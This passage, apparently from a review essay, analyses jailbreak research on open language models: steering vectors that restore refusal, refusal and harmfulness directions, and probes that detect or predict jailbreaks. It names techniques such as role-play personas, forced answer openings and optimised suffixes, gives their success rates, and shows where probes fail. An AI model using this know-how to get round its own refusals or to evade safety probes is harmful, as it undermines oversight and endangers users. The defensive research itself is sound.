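Ball and colleagues repeated the test at other layers of the 40-layer Qwen 14B, using only the automatic judge. At layer 4, 63–74% of the prompts still succeeded with the jailbreak vectors, little better than the 77% with a random vector. At layers 15 and 25, the best vectors brought the success rate below 1%, but the worst left it at 23% and 28%. At layer 40, the averages were 25–43%, but many of the answers were a single repeated token, so even that reduction means little. Layer 20, used in the main experiment, was the best of those tested. The results there barely changed when the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always choosing the most likely token.

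Subtracting the vectors also made the models worse at other tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna models and MPT, up to about 5 for the Llama models, and 16 for Qwen, which had the cleanest mitigation. Steering may have been too strong for Qwen, but a random vector of the same length left 61% of its jailbreaks working, so the size of the disturbance can't be the only reason the jailbreaks failed. The researchers used one layer and one strength per model, and expect that tuning these would reduce the loss of accuracy.

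Some steered answers were also poor in ways that attack success rate doesn't measure. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a role-play vector from Vicuna 13B, the model answered a question about smuggling with a long string of sentences beginning "It is illegal to". This answer is harmless and counts as a successful defence, but it is hardly a normal refusal.

### How moderate similarity can give complete transfer

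It may seem odd that vectors with a cosine of about 0.5 can cancel each other's effects almost completely. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the model refuses whenever the first is greater than 1.5. A plain harmful request has the activation (2, 0, 0), so the model refuses it. Two techniques shift this activation by

A = (−1, 1, 0)

B = (−1, 0, 1)

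Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so the cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

Under technique A the request moves to (1, 1, 0), and the model answers. Subtracting B gives

(1, 1, 0) − (−1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, −1)

The first coordinate is back at 2, so the model refuses again. Transfer is complete, even though the activation hasn't returned to its original position. B left A's shift along the second coordinate unchanged and added a shift along the third, but neither coordinate affects refusal.

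The cosine could be far lower without changing this result, because cancellation depends on how much of each vector lies along the coordinate that controls refusal. If the techniques were (−1, 3, 0) and (−1, 0, 3), the cosine would be 0.1 and each would still cancel the other. A high cosine doesn't guarantee transfer either. The vectors (−1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 0) have a cosine of 0.95, but subtracting the second from the activation of a prompt that uses the first leaves (1, 0, 0), which the model still answers.

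Rescaling the vectors to equal length, as in the transfer test, can therefore affect the outcome. For example, shortening B = (−1, 0, 3) to A's length of √2 gives roughly (−0.45, 0, 1.34). Subtracting this from (1, 1, 0) raises the first coordinate only to 1.45, just short of a refusal. A vector with a lot of wrapper content loses more of its useful part when rescaled. This could explain why the Wikipedia vector was among the weakest and the suffix vector among the strongest. The Wikipedia wrapper is the same for every request, so its content remains after averaging, while the optimised suffixes differ from request to request and should largely average out.

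Treating refusal as a single coordinate is a fair approximation for refusals that come from safety training. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one steering direction controlled these refusals almost as well as a larger set of directions did. Refusals in more general contexts had a more complex structure, and the same directions had little effect on them.

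Even if one direction is enough, there may be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They found several independent directions, and cones of directions in which every vector influences refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers process activations non-linearly and a change along one direction can alter the model's response to the other. So a low cosine between two jailbreak vectors wouldn't prove that they work separately.

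### From transfer to a shared mechanism

Ball and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that different jailbreak techniques use a shared mechanism. The results show that the vectors share a component that affects refusal, or at least that each vector contains something that can restore refusal. It is harder to establish whether the techniques themselves work the same way.

In another version of the example, the model refuses when the first coordinate minus the second is greater than 1.5. The first might stand for how harmful the request seems and the second for how strongly the prompt demands compliance. Technique A now lowers the first coordinate by 1, and technique C raises the second by 1. Their vectors, (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are at right angles, and the techniques succeed for different reasons. But subtracting C's vector from the activation of a prompt that uses A gives (1,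 −1, 0). The difference is then 2, so the model refuses. The subtraction leaves the first coordinate as A set it, and restores refusal only because both techniques affect the same final decision.

The positive cosines make complete independence like this unlikely for most of Ball and colleagues' techniques, and they have other evidence that part of what the vectors share is a weaker representation of harm. But success in the transfer test doesn't distinguish a shared cause from compensation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar point in general terms. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the model's output scores, and v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

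J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to a first approximation while pointing in different directions. The two researchers also extracted vectors for traits such as formality and politeness by two different methods. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference in their effects was small in every case. This experiment is weaker than the algebra, because two vectors also look equivalent if neither has much effect at the strength used.

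A random vector, used as a control, stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks in the four susceptible models, so many of the successful prompts were easy to disrupt. Its effect was very uneven. On MPT 7B, only 5% of the prompts with fake JSON examples still worked, while all of those using one of the Wikipedia wrappers did. On Vicuna 13B, the random vector reduced the model's output to a line break for one technique, which the researchers recorded as 0% success. Excluding that case raises the average success rate under the random vector from 66% to 72%, which makes the comparison slightly more favourable to the jailbreak vectors. Ball and colleagues also noticed that the random vector often produced answers that no longer addressed the question, whereas most jailbreak vectors produced a direct refusal.

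*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows, using vectors for simple tasks, that a random vector is a weak control. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparison vectors of equal length exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, three structured comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67, and a random one scored 0.18. A test with only the random vector would have made the intended vector look specific in both models. Ball and colleagues compared the cosines against those of their Italian and happiness vectors, but did not subtract these two vectors in the transfer test. Subtracting the Italian vector would be an obvious next step. If that restored refusal nearly as well as subtracting the jailbreak vectors does, the case for a shared jailbreak component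 would be much weaker.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) gives some support to that possibility. It reports that steering vectors reliably change jailbreak success rates because they interfere with refusal, and that removing their refusal component reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Random vectors don't always have a large effect. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text, where adding an image to a harmful request can jailbreak the model. Their direction runs from the average activation on refused prompts to the average on prompts that succeeded as jailbreaks. They remove only the part of the image's effect along this direction, and only when that part is large enough. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, this reduced attack success on one dataset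 from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Ball and colleagues subtract a vector of fixed length at every token for every prompt, which probably disturbs the model more.

The same experiment gives cleaner evidence that directions transfer between datasets and topics. Directions from two other datasets worked almost as well as the original, with results within 1.7 points of it on every dataset. A direction built from one category of harm, such as violence, also worked on the other four, reducing jailbreak success from 77–92% to 4–25%. All these tests used the same kind of image, so they don't show whether directions transfer between techniques.

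### Selection, sample size and harmless requests

Ball and colleagues steered only prompts that had already succeeded, so any change to the activations could lower the success rate but not raise it. The drop from 100% therefore exaggerates the effect. The 57–71% success rate with a random vector is a fairer baseline, and the reduction to 0–14% is still large by comparison.

With 20 prompts per technique, the result for each pair is imprecise. Even if a vector stops all 20 jailbreaks, the technique's true success rate with that vector could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The averages for each vector are more reliable because they cover at least 240 prompts in the susceptible models. But each model had only one random vector, and the standard deviations Ball and colleagues report measure variation across techniques, so it is unknown how much the control results would change with a different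 random vector.

The largest gap is that Ball and colleagues did not measure how often subtracting a jailbreak vector makes a model refuse harmless requests. A vector that made a model refuse everything would score perfectly in the transfer test. MMLU is a poor substitute for that measurement, since most of its questions are far from the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses. In the three-coordinate example, the model answers a harmless request at (0.8, 0, 0), but subtracting B moves the request to (1.8, 0, −1) and the model refuses.

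A test in the appendix provides weak evidence that subtracting a jailbreak vector could make models refuse harmless requests. To check their harmfulness vector, the researchers added it while the models answered harmless questions, and Vicuna 13B declined to say where to find online gardening communities. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one pushes activations partly towards it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found more refusals of benign prompts under steering, but with different vectors.

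### Evidence that techniques also differ

*MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasises how differently attacks affect the activations. The researchers compared 40 kinds of attack on five open models, using 100,000 pairs of clean and attacked prompts. The attacks fall into eight categories, including persuasive rewriting, encodings, multi-turn conversations, and threats that are not jailbreaks, such as planting false documents in a database. For each attack, the researchers measured how far it moved the last-token activation at each layer and summarised these shifts in a profile of eight numbers. They then left out each attack in turn and assigned it to the category with the closest average profile. This was correct for 82.5% of the attacks, whereas random labels would rarely give more than 25%.

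Each kind of attack therefore has a recognisable profile. This doesn't contradict Ball and colleagues, because the profiles measure only the size of the shift at each depth, not its direction. Two techniques could have different profiles and still share the component that affects refusal. Guo and colleagues also report that the size of a shift doesn't reliably predict whether an attack works, since a harmless change of encoding or damage to the model's weights can produce a large shift.

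*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) warns that a direction learned from one type of attack may not generalise to others, because different strategies change the residual stream in different ways. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed to predict success for held-out techniques, which also fits this view better than it fits a single shared direction.

### Textual and physical danger in models that plan for robots

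*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds similar cosines to those of Ball and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion. It examines language models that plan household tasks for robots. It separates "textual jailbreaks", such as an instruction to ignite a curtain, from "physical jailbreaks", such as an instruction to microwave an egg, where the words are innocent but the action is dangerous. The directions for these are closer to two kinds of harmfulness direction than to directions for jailbreak techniques, because neither type of instruction rewords a request that the model refused.

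The researchers used 300 safe instructions, 113 textual jailbreaks and 187 physical ones. They subtracted the average activation for the safe instructions from the average for each unsafe group, and trained a separate probe for each group. The table gives the angles between the two directions, and their cosines, for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two rows show how well each probe detected the kind of danger it was not trained on.

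| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between mean differences | 49° (0.65) | 55° (0.58) | 63° (0.45) | 68° (0.38) |
| Angle between probe weights | 76° (0.24) | 74° (0.27) | 72° (0.32) | 72° (0.31) |
| Physical cases found by the textual probe | 20% | 32% | 33% | 32% |
| Textual cases found by the physical probe | 68% | 76% | 73% | 85% |

The cosines between mean differences overlap with Ball and colleagues' averages of 0.49 to 0.66. Ball and colleagues take such values as a sign of a common mechanism, while Wang and colleagues describe the two directions as separable. Both descriptions fit vectors that share a component and also differ, and we can't tell from the cosine which part matters for a given purpose.

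The textual probe missed at least two thirds of the physical cases, but the physical probe found most of the textual ones. A simpler classifier, which compared each activation with the average activations for safe and textual cases, found 44–62% of the physical cases and wrongly flagged 16–22% of the safe instructions. The researchers did not steer with either direction, so we don't know whether one would cancel the other's effect on behaviour.

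They also measured how large an angle random splits produce, which Ball and colleagues did not do for their cosines. For the 3B model, they split the unsafe instructions at random into groups of 113 and 187, trained a probe on each, and measured the angle between the probes' weights. Over 200 splits the average was 60°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°, compared with 76° between the textual and physical probes. The textual and physical directions therefore differ by more than chance, but random splitting alone produces most of the 76° angle. The researchers did not complete this test for the larger models.

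Some of the angle between the two directions may also reflect how the unsafe instructions were divided, rather than how the models represent danger. The researchers labelled an unsafe instruction as textual if it contained any of 25 keywords and as physical otherwise. "Break" appears in 34 of the textual cases and in only one safe instruction. A probe for textual danger can do well by detecting such words, but it would miss the physical cases, which don't contain them. A classifier based only on word frequencies told safe from unsafe instructions with 80% accuracy.

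## What the shared part of the directions represents

Subtracting one technique's jailbreak vector often restores refusal on prompts that use another, so the vectors must share something that affects refusal. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The jailbreak may weaken the model's representation of the request as harmful. It may leave that representation intact but add a push towards compliance that outweighs it. Or the model may represent harm at one token and determine whether to refuse at a later one, with the jailbreak disrupting only the later step. Which explanation is right matters for defence, because a monitor that measures the model's representation of harmfulness would miss a jailbreak that weakens it but could catch one that only prevents refusal.

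### A weaker harmfulness signal

Ball and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of harmfulness. They measured the cosine similarity between their harmfulness vector and the activations of the 20 tokens before and after the end of the instruction. For plain harmful requests in Vicuna 13B, the similarity rose steeply towards the end of the instruction and then tended to fall during the answer. Every jailbreak technique lowered the similarity at the end of the instruction. The reductions were similar in the other models except MPT 7B, where they were much smaller.

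This can't be the whole explanation, because the techniques that lower the signal most aren't the ones that succeed most often. Hiding the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 14B, asking the model to play an "evil confidant" lowered the signal relatively little but succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues also averaged over successful prompts only, so we can't tell whether failed attempts with the same technique lower the signal just as much.

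In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from five models and seven techniques. They trained probes to separate safe from harmful prompts and found that jailbreaks move a harmful prompt's activations towards the safe side. But when they translated the probe's direction into words, its two ends corresponded to agreement and refusal, as in "Sure" and "Sorry". The direction may therefore measure whether the model is about to agree or refuse more than how harmful it perceives the prompt to be. They also report that the shift correlates strongly with the activity of particular model components, but we should expect some correlation because they used the same direction to choose those components.

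### Taking the harmfulness direction out

Ball and colleagues next examined how much of the transfer between techniques depends on harmfulness. From each jailbreak vector, they projected out the harmfulness vector at the same layer. The resulting residual vectors were nearly as similar to one another as the original vectors. This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose two jailbreak vectors have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and −0.4 with the harmfulness vector. The cosine between their residuals is

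(0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.52

The jailbreak vectors' moderate opposition to the harmfulness direction therefore explains little of their similarity, but it could still explain most of their effect on refusal. To check this, Ball and colleagues repeated their steering test with the residual vectors. The table gives the average share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked under steering. The last column is calculated from these averages as (random − residual) / (random − jailbreak), which is the fraction of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over a random vector that remains after the harmfulness direction is removed.

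| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Residual vectors | Random vector | Advantage that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% | 31% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% | 52% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% (probably 18.8%) | 85.3% | 60% (probably 80%) |
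| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% | 51% |

The published summary gives the same residual result for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, including the standard deviation. This looks like a copying error. The detailed results for Llama 3 8B list two residual vectors, at 37.5% and 0%, which average 18.75%. The three for Llama 3.2 3B average 35.4%, which matches the summary.

On the Vicuna models and Llama 2, removing the harmfulness direction takes away about 70% of the jailbreak vectors' advantage, which is good evidence that this direction, or something that overlaps with it, accounts for much of their effect on those models. The residual vectors still outperform the random vector in every model, so it doesn't account for all of the effect. The margin is only 17 to 18 points on the Vicuna models, and a different random vector could narrow it, since only one was used per model. On Qwen the margin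 is 32 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of random vector.

The test probably reveals little about MPT, even though MPT looks like the best evidence for a mechanism unrelated to harm. MPT's jailbreak vectors don't clearly point away from its harmfulness vector, so projecting that vector out changes them little. The harmfulness vector may also be poor. In the printed examples of steering with it on harmless questions, the other three susceptible models refused, while MPT gave a short disclaimer and then listed peaceful ways to campaign for social change.

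The vector that remains after the projection also varies with the technique. On Vicuna 13B, the residual vector for the ban on long words left only 10% of jailbreaks working, and the one for the ban on refusal phrases left 20%. Both techniques give the model strict rules about wording, so their vectors may partly push it towards following instructions. The residual vector for hiding a request among unrelated tasks left 68%, no better than a random vector. This result agrees with the harmfulness signal, which had one of its largest drops under this technique.

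Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single contrast may not capture everything the model represents about harm. Any harmfulness outside their one direction would stay in the residual vectors and look like a separate mechanism.

### Harm that the model still registers

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their toxic and jailbreak concepts that the model still recognises the harm but the jailbreak concept overrides it. An earlier study that Ball and colleagues cite also found that Vicuna could still tell harmful from harmless instructions under two types of jailbreak.

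These findings conflict less with Ball and colleagues' than they appear to, because the two groups measured different things. To detect the toxic concept, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average benign activation from a prompt's activation, take the cosine between the result and the toxic direction, and check whether the cosine exceeds a threshold. Ball and colleagues measure how far the harmfulness signal falls below its level for a plain harmful request. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on a harmfulness scale, plain harmful ones score 10, and the threshold is 4. A jailbroken request that scores 6 has lost much of its harmfulness signal but still counts as toxic.

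The claim that one concept overrides the other needs separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues' defence strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept together, so its success doesn't show which change matters.

Forced openings are a cleaner case when the words of agreement are at the start of the model's answer instead of in the prompt. Each token's activation depends only on the tokens up to it, so the answer can't change the activations on the request. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this technique in several small open models and one with 14 billion parameters. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a harm probe's scores averaged 0.98 for harmful requests that the model answered under the attack, 0.97 for harmful requests that it refused without the attack, and 0.06 for benign requests. The model complied even though its activations clearly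 represented the requests as harmful.

Kwon points out that Zhang and colleagues' account can't explain this case either, because the prompt contains nothing extra that could carry a jailbreak concept. The push comes from the tendency to continue text consistently. A base model with no safety training depended on the forced opening in much the same way. With a weaker opening, which the model resisted on 41 of 70 requests, the harm score modestly predicted which requests it would refuse (area under the curve 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). Harm therefore still affected refusals when the push was weak enough, as Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives would suggest.

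Kwon also added the harm direction back to the activations under the full attack. This restored refusal on 42% of requests when done over the first half of a short stretch of the answer, and on 6% when done over the second half. Adding a random direction over the whole stretch restored refusal on 14%, and adding the harm direction over the prompt had no effect. For this technique, then, the failure happens as the answer begins.

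### Separate signals at separate tokens

The AdaSteer team separated harmfulness from refusal by choosing different contrast sets. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead separated them by token position. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token after it. At each position, they built one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the activations were closer to when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

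At the end of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the final marker, they grouped by whether the model had refused them. Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

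Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone can't show that the two have different meanings. To separate them, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

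The opposite results show that the directions aren't interchangeable. They are weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' further claim that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for harmful requests too.

The researchers then looked at prompts that had jailbroken the models through optimised suffixes, persuasion or templates. At the final marker, these prompts mostly resembled requests that the model accepts, but at the end of the instruction, some still resembled harmful requests. On a Qwen2 model, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasion prompts. The other quarter looked harmless even at the position where the signal should be clearest. Arditi and colleagues had already found that optimised suffixes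 suppress the refusal direction, which is consistent with a failure at the later step.

A follow-up suggests that the answer depends on the technique. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, for three techniques that had succeeded:

| Technique | Harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction | Refusal signal at the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | stays high | falls |
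| Rewriting by a second model | falls below zero | stays active |
| Request disguised as a coding task | falls | falls |

The result for the persona prompt is consistent with the model recognising the harm but failing to refuse, and the result for the coding task is consistent with the idea that jailbreaks hide the harm from the model. The result for rewriting is puzzling, because a prompt that activates the refusal direction should lead to a refusal. Chua and colleagues built both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts taken from different datasets, so differences in phrasing between the datasets may have affected what the directions measure.

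They also fine-tuned the model to make the two signals rise together on harmful requests. This training should help against a jailbreak that leaves either signal in place. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of rewriting from 47% to 6%, but that of the coding disguise only from 35% to 29%, apparently because the disguised requests produced too little harm signal for the training to help much.

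The harm signal returned when the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer and found that those for the persona and rewriting techniques resembled those for ordinary harmful text. The signal for the coding technique was weaker but still distinct. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. However, a direction built by contrasting harmful answers with benign ones could also be responding to harmful words the model has already written.

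*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) avoids this problem by examining diffusion language models, which start with every position in the answer masked and fill them in over several steps. A classifier that read these positions while all were still masked gave a median score of 0.998 when the model went on to comply with a harmful request, and 0.008 when it refused a benign one. The signal therefore tracks harm more than refusal, before the model has produced any harmful text. One in ten benign refusals still scored above 0.9, so the signal probably also contains some information about refusal.

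### How the measurements could fit together

Part of the disagreement may come from the wrapper's effect on all requests, harmful or harmless. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness measurements include this effect, as do their jailbreak vectors. Suppose plain harmful requests score 10 for harmfulness and plain harmless ones score 0, and a role-play wrapper lowers both by 5. The harmful request's score halves to 5, but the harmless request's score falls to −5, so the gap is still 10 and the model has lost no information about which is which. A later layer with a fixed threshold might still stop refusing the harmful request.

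The choice of layer may matter as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. If the directions also overlap in the middle layers that Ball and colleagues used, then projecting out harmfulness also removed some of the refusal direction, and the residual test overstates the role of perceived harm. Ball and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the harmfulness measurements with the vector averaged over every token, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT.

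Probe results also depend on token position. A probe at the end of the instruction can detect a strong harmfulness signal while another at the markers finds an activation similar to that of an accepted request. Both readings are correct, but they don't show how information passes from one token to the other.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

To distinguish the explanations, researchers need to put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, read the difference between them at both positions, and then try to restore refusal. In their simplest forms, the explanations predict different results:

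| Explanation | Harmful–harmless difference at the request | Difference just before the answer | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak hides the harm | shrinks | shrinks | Adding harmfulness at the request |
| A push towards compliance outweighs the harm | remains | remains, but both kinds of request move towards compliance | Subtracting the push |
| Recognised harm no longer leads to refusal | remains | shrinks | Restoring the difference just before the answer |

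Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, come closest to running this experiment. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and put both into four role-play wrappers. At each position, let r be the average harmful-minus-harmless difference without the wrapper and d the same difference with it. Their score is

ρ = (d·r) / ‖r‖²

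A score of 1 means the wrapper preserves the difference along its original direction, and a score of 0 means it removes that component. For example, if the original difference is r = (4, 0) and the difference after wrapping is d = (3, 1), the score is 12/16 = 0.75. Any shift the wrapper adds equally to both requests cancels out of d.

In late layers of three models, when role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the score fell from 0.75–0.80 at the request to 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. The harm was still visible at the request, but most of the difference was gone by the time the model was about to reply. This matches the last row of the table and is evidence against a simple constant push, which would cancel out of d and leave the later score near 1.

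The later score was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, for requests that the model still refused inside the role-play wrapper. Role-play therefore weakens the difference even when it fails as a jailbreak, and the gap in scores between successful and failed jailbreaks is fairly small. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the pattern as a change between positions but do not claim to have found how the signal travels.

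Their interventions show that the activations just before the answer affect the outcome. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal on every request at the best settings, though they built and tested these directions on the same requests. In a stricter test on separate requests, they shifted the activations towards the average for prompts without one part of the wrapper. When the wrapper had no persona, this increased refusal on average in all four models. But undoing the effect of the fictional scenario also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edit changed the models' willingness to answer in general.

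The comparison has two small weaknesses. First, in every model except Gemma, the plain prompts had a system message and the wrapped ones did not, so the scores include the effect of removing it. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11. Second, nobody independently checked the harmless counterparts, and the researchers found one that was still harmful.

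Chowdhury and colleagues tested only role-play, and Chua and colleagues' persona result already suggested that the harm signal survives role-play. Disguises that rewrite or encode the request would be a harder test, because they lowered the harm signal at the request itself. Since these techniques alter the request instead of surrounding it with fixed text, researchers would have to rewrite or encode each harmless counterpart in the same way and check that the two versions still differed only in harm.

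## Whether success can be predicted for techniques not seen in training

If jailbreak techniques share a mechanism, a probe trained to predict success on some techniques should also predict it on others. Kirch and colleagues tested this on five open chat models and found that accuracy usually drops sharply on a technique held out of training. They conclude that different techniques exploit different, non-linear features of the prompt. This seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' earlier finding that one technique's vector could cancel another's effect. Either the techniques have little in common, or they share something that the probes did not detect.

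### Accuracy on known and held-out techniques

Kirch and colleagues tried 300 requests on each model, both unmodified and with each of 35 techniques, for a total of 10,800 attempts per model. The HarmBench judge classified 5–12% of the attempts as successful on four of the models and 36% on Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety training.

Besides the linear probe, they trained two non-linear ones. The MLP probe passes the activation through a hidden layer of eight units before scoring it, and the transformer probe turns the activation into a sequence of eight short vectors and applies two layers of attention. All three probes read the last prompt token's activation, averaged over all layers, before the model has written anything.

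To test generalisation, the researchers held out each of the most successful techniques in turn and trained new probes on the others. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over the held-out techniques where relevant.

| Model | Known: linear | Known: MLP | Held-out: linear | Held-out: transformer | Held-out: MLP | Best technique's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 52% | 35% |
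| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 86% | 62% | 56% | 55% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 81% | 64% | 62% | 55% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 87% | 79% | 76% | 74% | over 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 81% | 41% | 48% | 51% | over 60% |

The MLP probes were no better than the linear ones. On held-out techniques, they did better on Gemma and Qwen and worse on the other three models, averaging 57% across the five models compared with 59% for the linear probes. They also had no advantage on known techniques, where we would at least expect one if success depended on non-linear features that a small network can learn.

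Errors by the judge limit how well any probe can predict success. On Gemma, HarmBench marked 5.6% of attempts as successes. If it wrongly marked 2% of the failures as successes, about a third of the labelled successes would really be failures.

The held-out figures are also harder to interpret than they look. An accuracy below 50% seems worse than guessing, but the held-out sets don't appear to be balanced. Nearly all contain 300 prompts, one for each request, so half of them are successes only if the technique happened to work half the time. If s is the technique's success rate, then

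accuracy = s × (share of successes predicted correctly) + (1 − s) × (share of failures predicted correctly)

When a technique's success rate s is small, accuracy depends mostly on how often the probe predicts success for attempts that fail. On Llama 3.2 3B, no technique worked more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be at least 86% accurate on every technique. The linear probe's accuracy was 64%.

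A probe can score badly on an unseen technique and still have found a feature that techniques share. Suppose that on known techniques, successful prompts score 1 and failed ones −1, so training puts the threshold at 0. A new wrapper contains wording that adds 3 to every score. Successes now score 4 and failures 2, so the probe predicts success for all of them. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%, although it still ranks every success above every failure. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which doesn't distinguish a probe that has lost the signal from one whose scores have shifted.

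In an earlier workshop version covering only Gemma 7B, Kirch and colleagues did balance the held-out sets. The linear probe averaged 64% and the MLP probe 59%, compared with 93% and 87% on known techniques. This is better evidence that prediction transfers weakly, although balancing doesn't correct a shifted threshold, and some sets had fewer than 100 prompts. Jailbreak success rates also changed a great deal between versions. Prompts that began with five made-up dialogues worked on Gemma 83% of the time in the first version, but no technique worked more than 35% of the time in the second.

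### Probes that learn the wrong pattern

Research on detecting malicious prompts helps show whether a probe fails on new data because it has lost the signal or because its scores have shifted relative to its threshold. Wang and colleagues, whose harmless rewrites fooled such detectors, also trained probes on one malicious dataset and tested them on others. On Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% and 0.4% on two new sets of harmful requests. Random guessing would get about half right. The probe instead classified almost every new harmful request as benign, which is what would happen if the new data had shifted all the scores. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The probes also reacted to trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40–80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

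Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured ranking instead, which needs no threshold. He combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, left out one dataset at a time, and computed the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from familiar datasets and 0.912 when they came from a new one. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points. This is a serious loss for a detector, but much smaller than the collapse Wang and colleagues saw. Fomin's probes also had many more datasets to learn from, so the choice of measure alone doesn't explain the difference between the studies. His probes still relied partly on the source of the prompts, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

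Where researchers read the activation can also matter. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This improved detection on 22 of 27 combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, with average gains of up to about 4 AUC points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". On a Gemma model, the instruction also brought the directions for different sources of malicious prompts closer together, and a probe tested on a source it had not seen reached an AUC of 0.93 with the instruction and 0.74 without it. On Llama and Qwen models, the AUC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without it. A shared direction may therefore be hard to find at the end of a prompt but much clearer a few tokens later, and Kirch and colleagues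 read only one position.

Probes can also fail to rank unfamiliar prompts correctly. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), linear probes on the responses of attention heads had an AUC of 0.95–0.99 on familiar data but only 0.01–0.08 on Japanese prompts, which means they ranked the Japanese prompts almost exactly backwards. Reversing the scores would give an excellent detector for these prompts, but discovering this would require labelled Japanese examples.

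Some probes transfer well. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 8B to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model has been asked to process. Probes trained on any one of six types of injection ranked examples of the other five perfectly. These types are probably more alike than role-play and a gibberish suffix are, because they all insert an instruction where there should only be data.

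These probes all detect attacks, which is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed. A detector can use almost any difference between attacks and ordinary prompts. In Kirch and colleagues' data, the successes and failures are both harmful requests, often in the same wrapper.

### Steering with the probes

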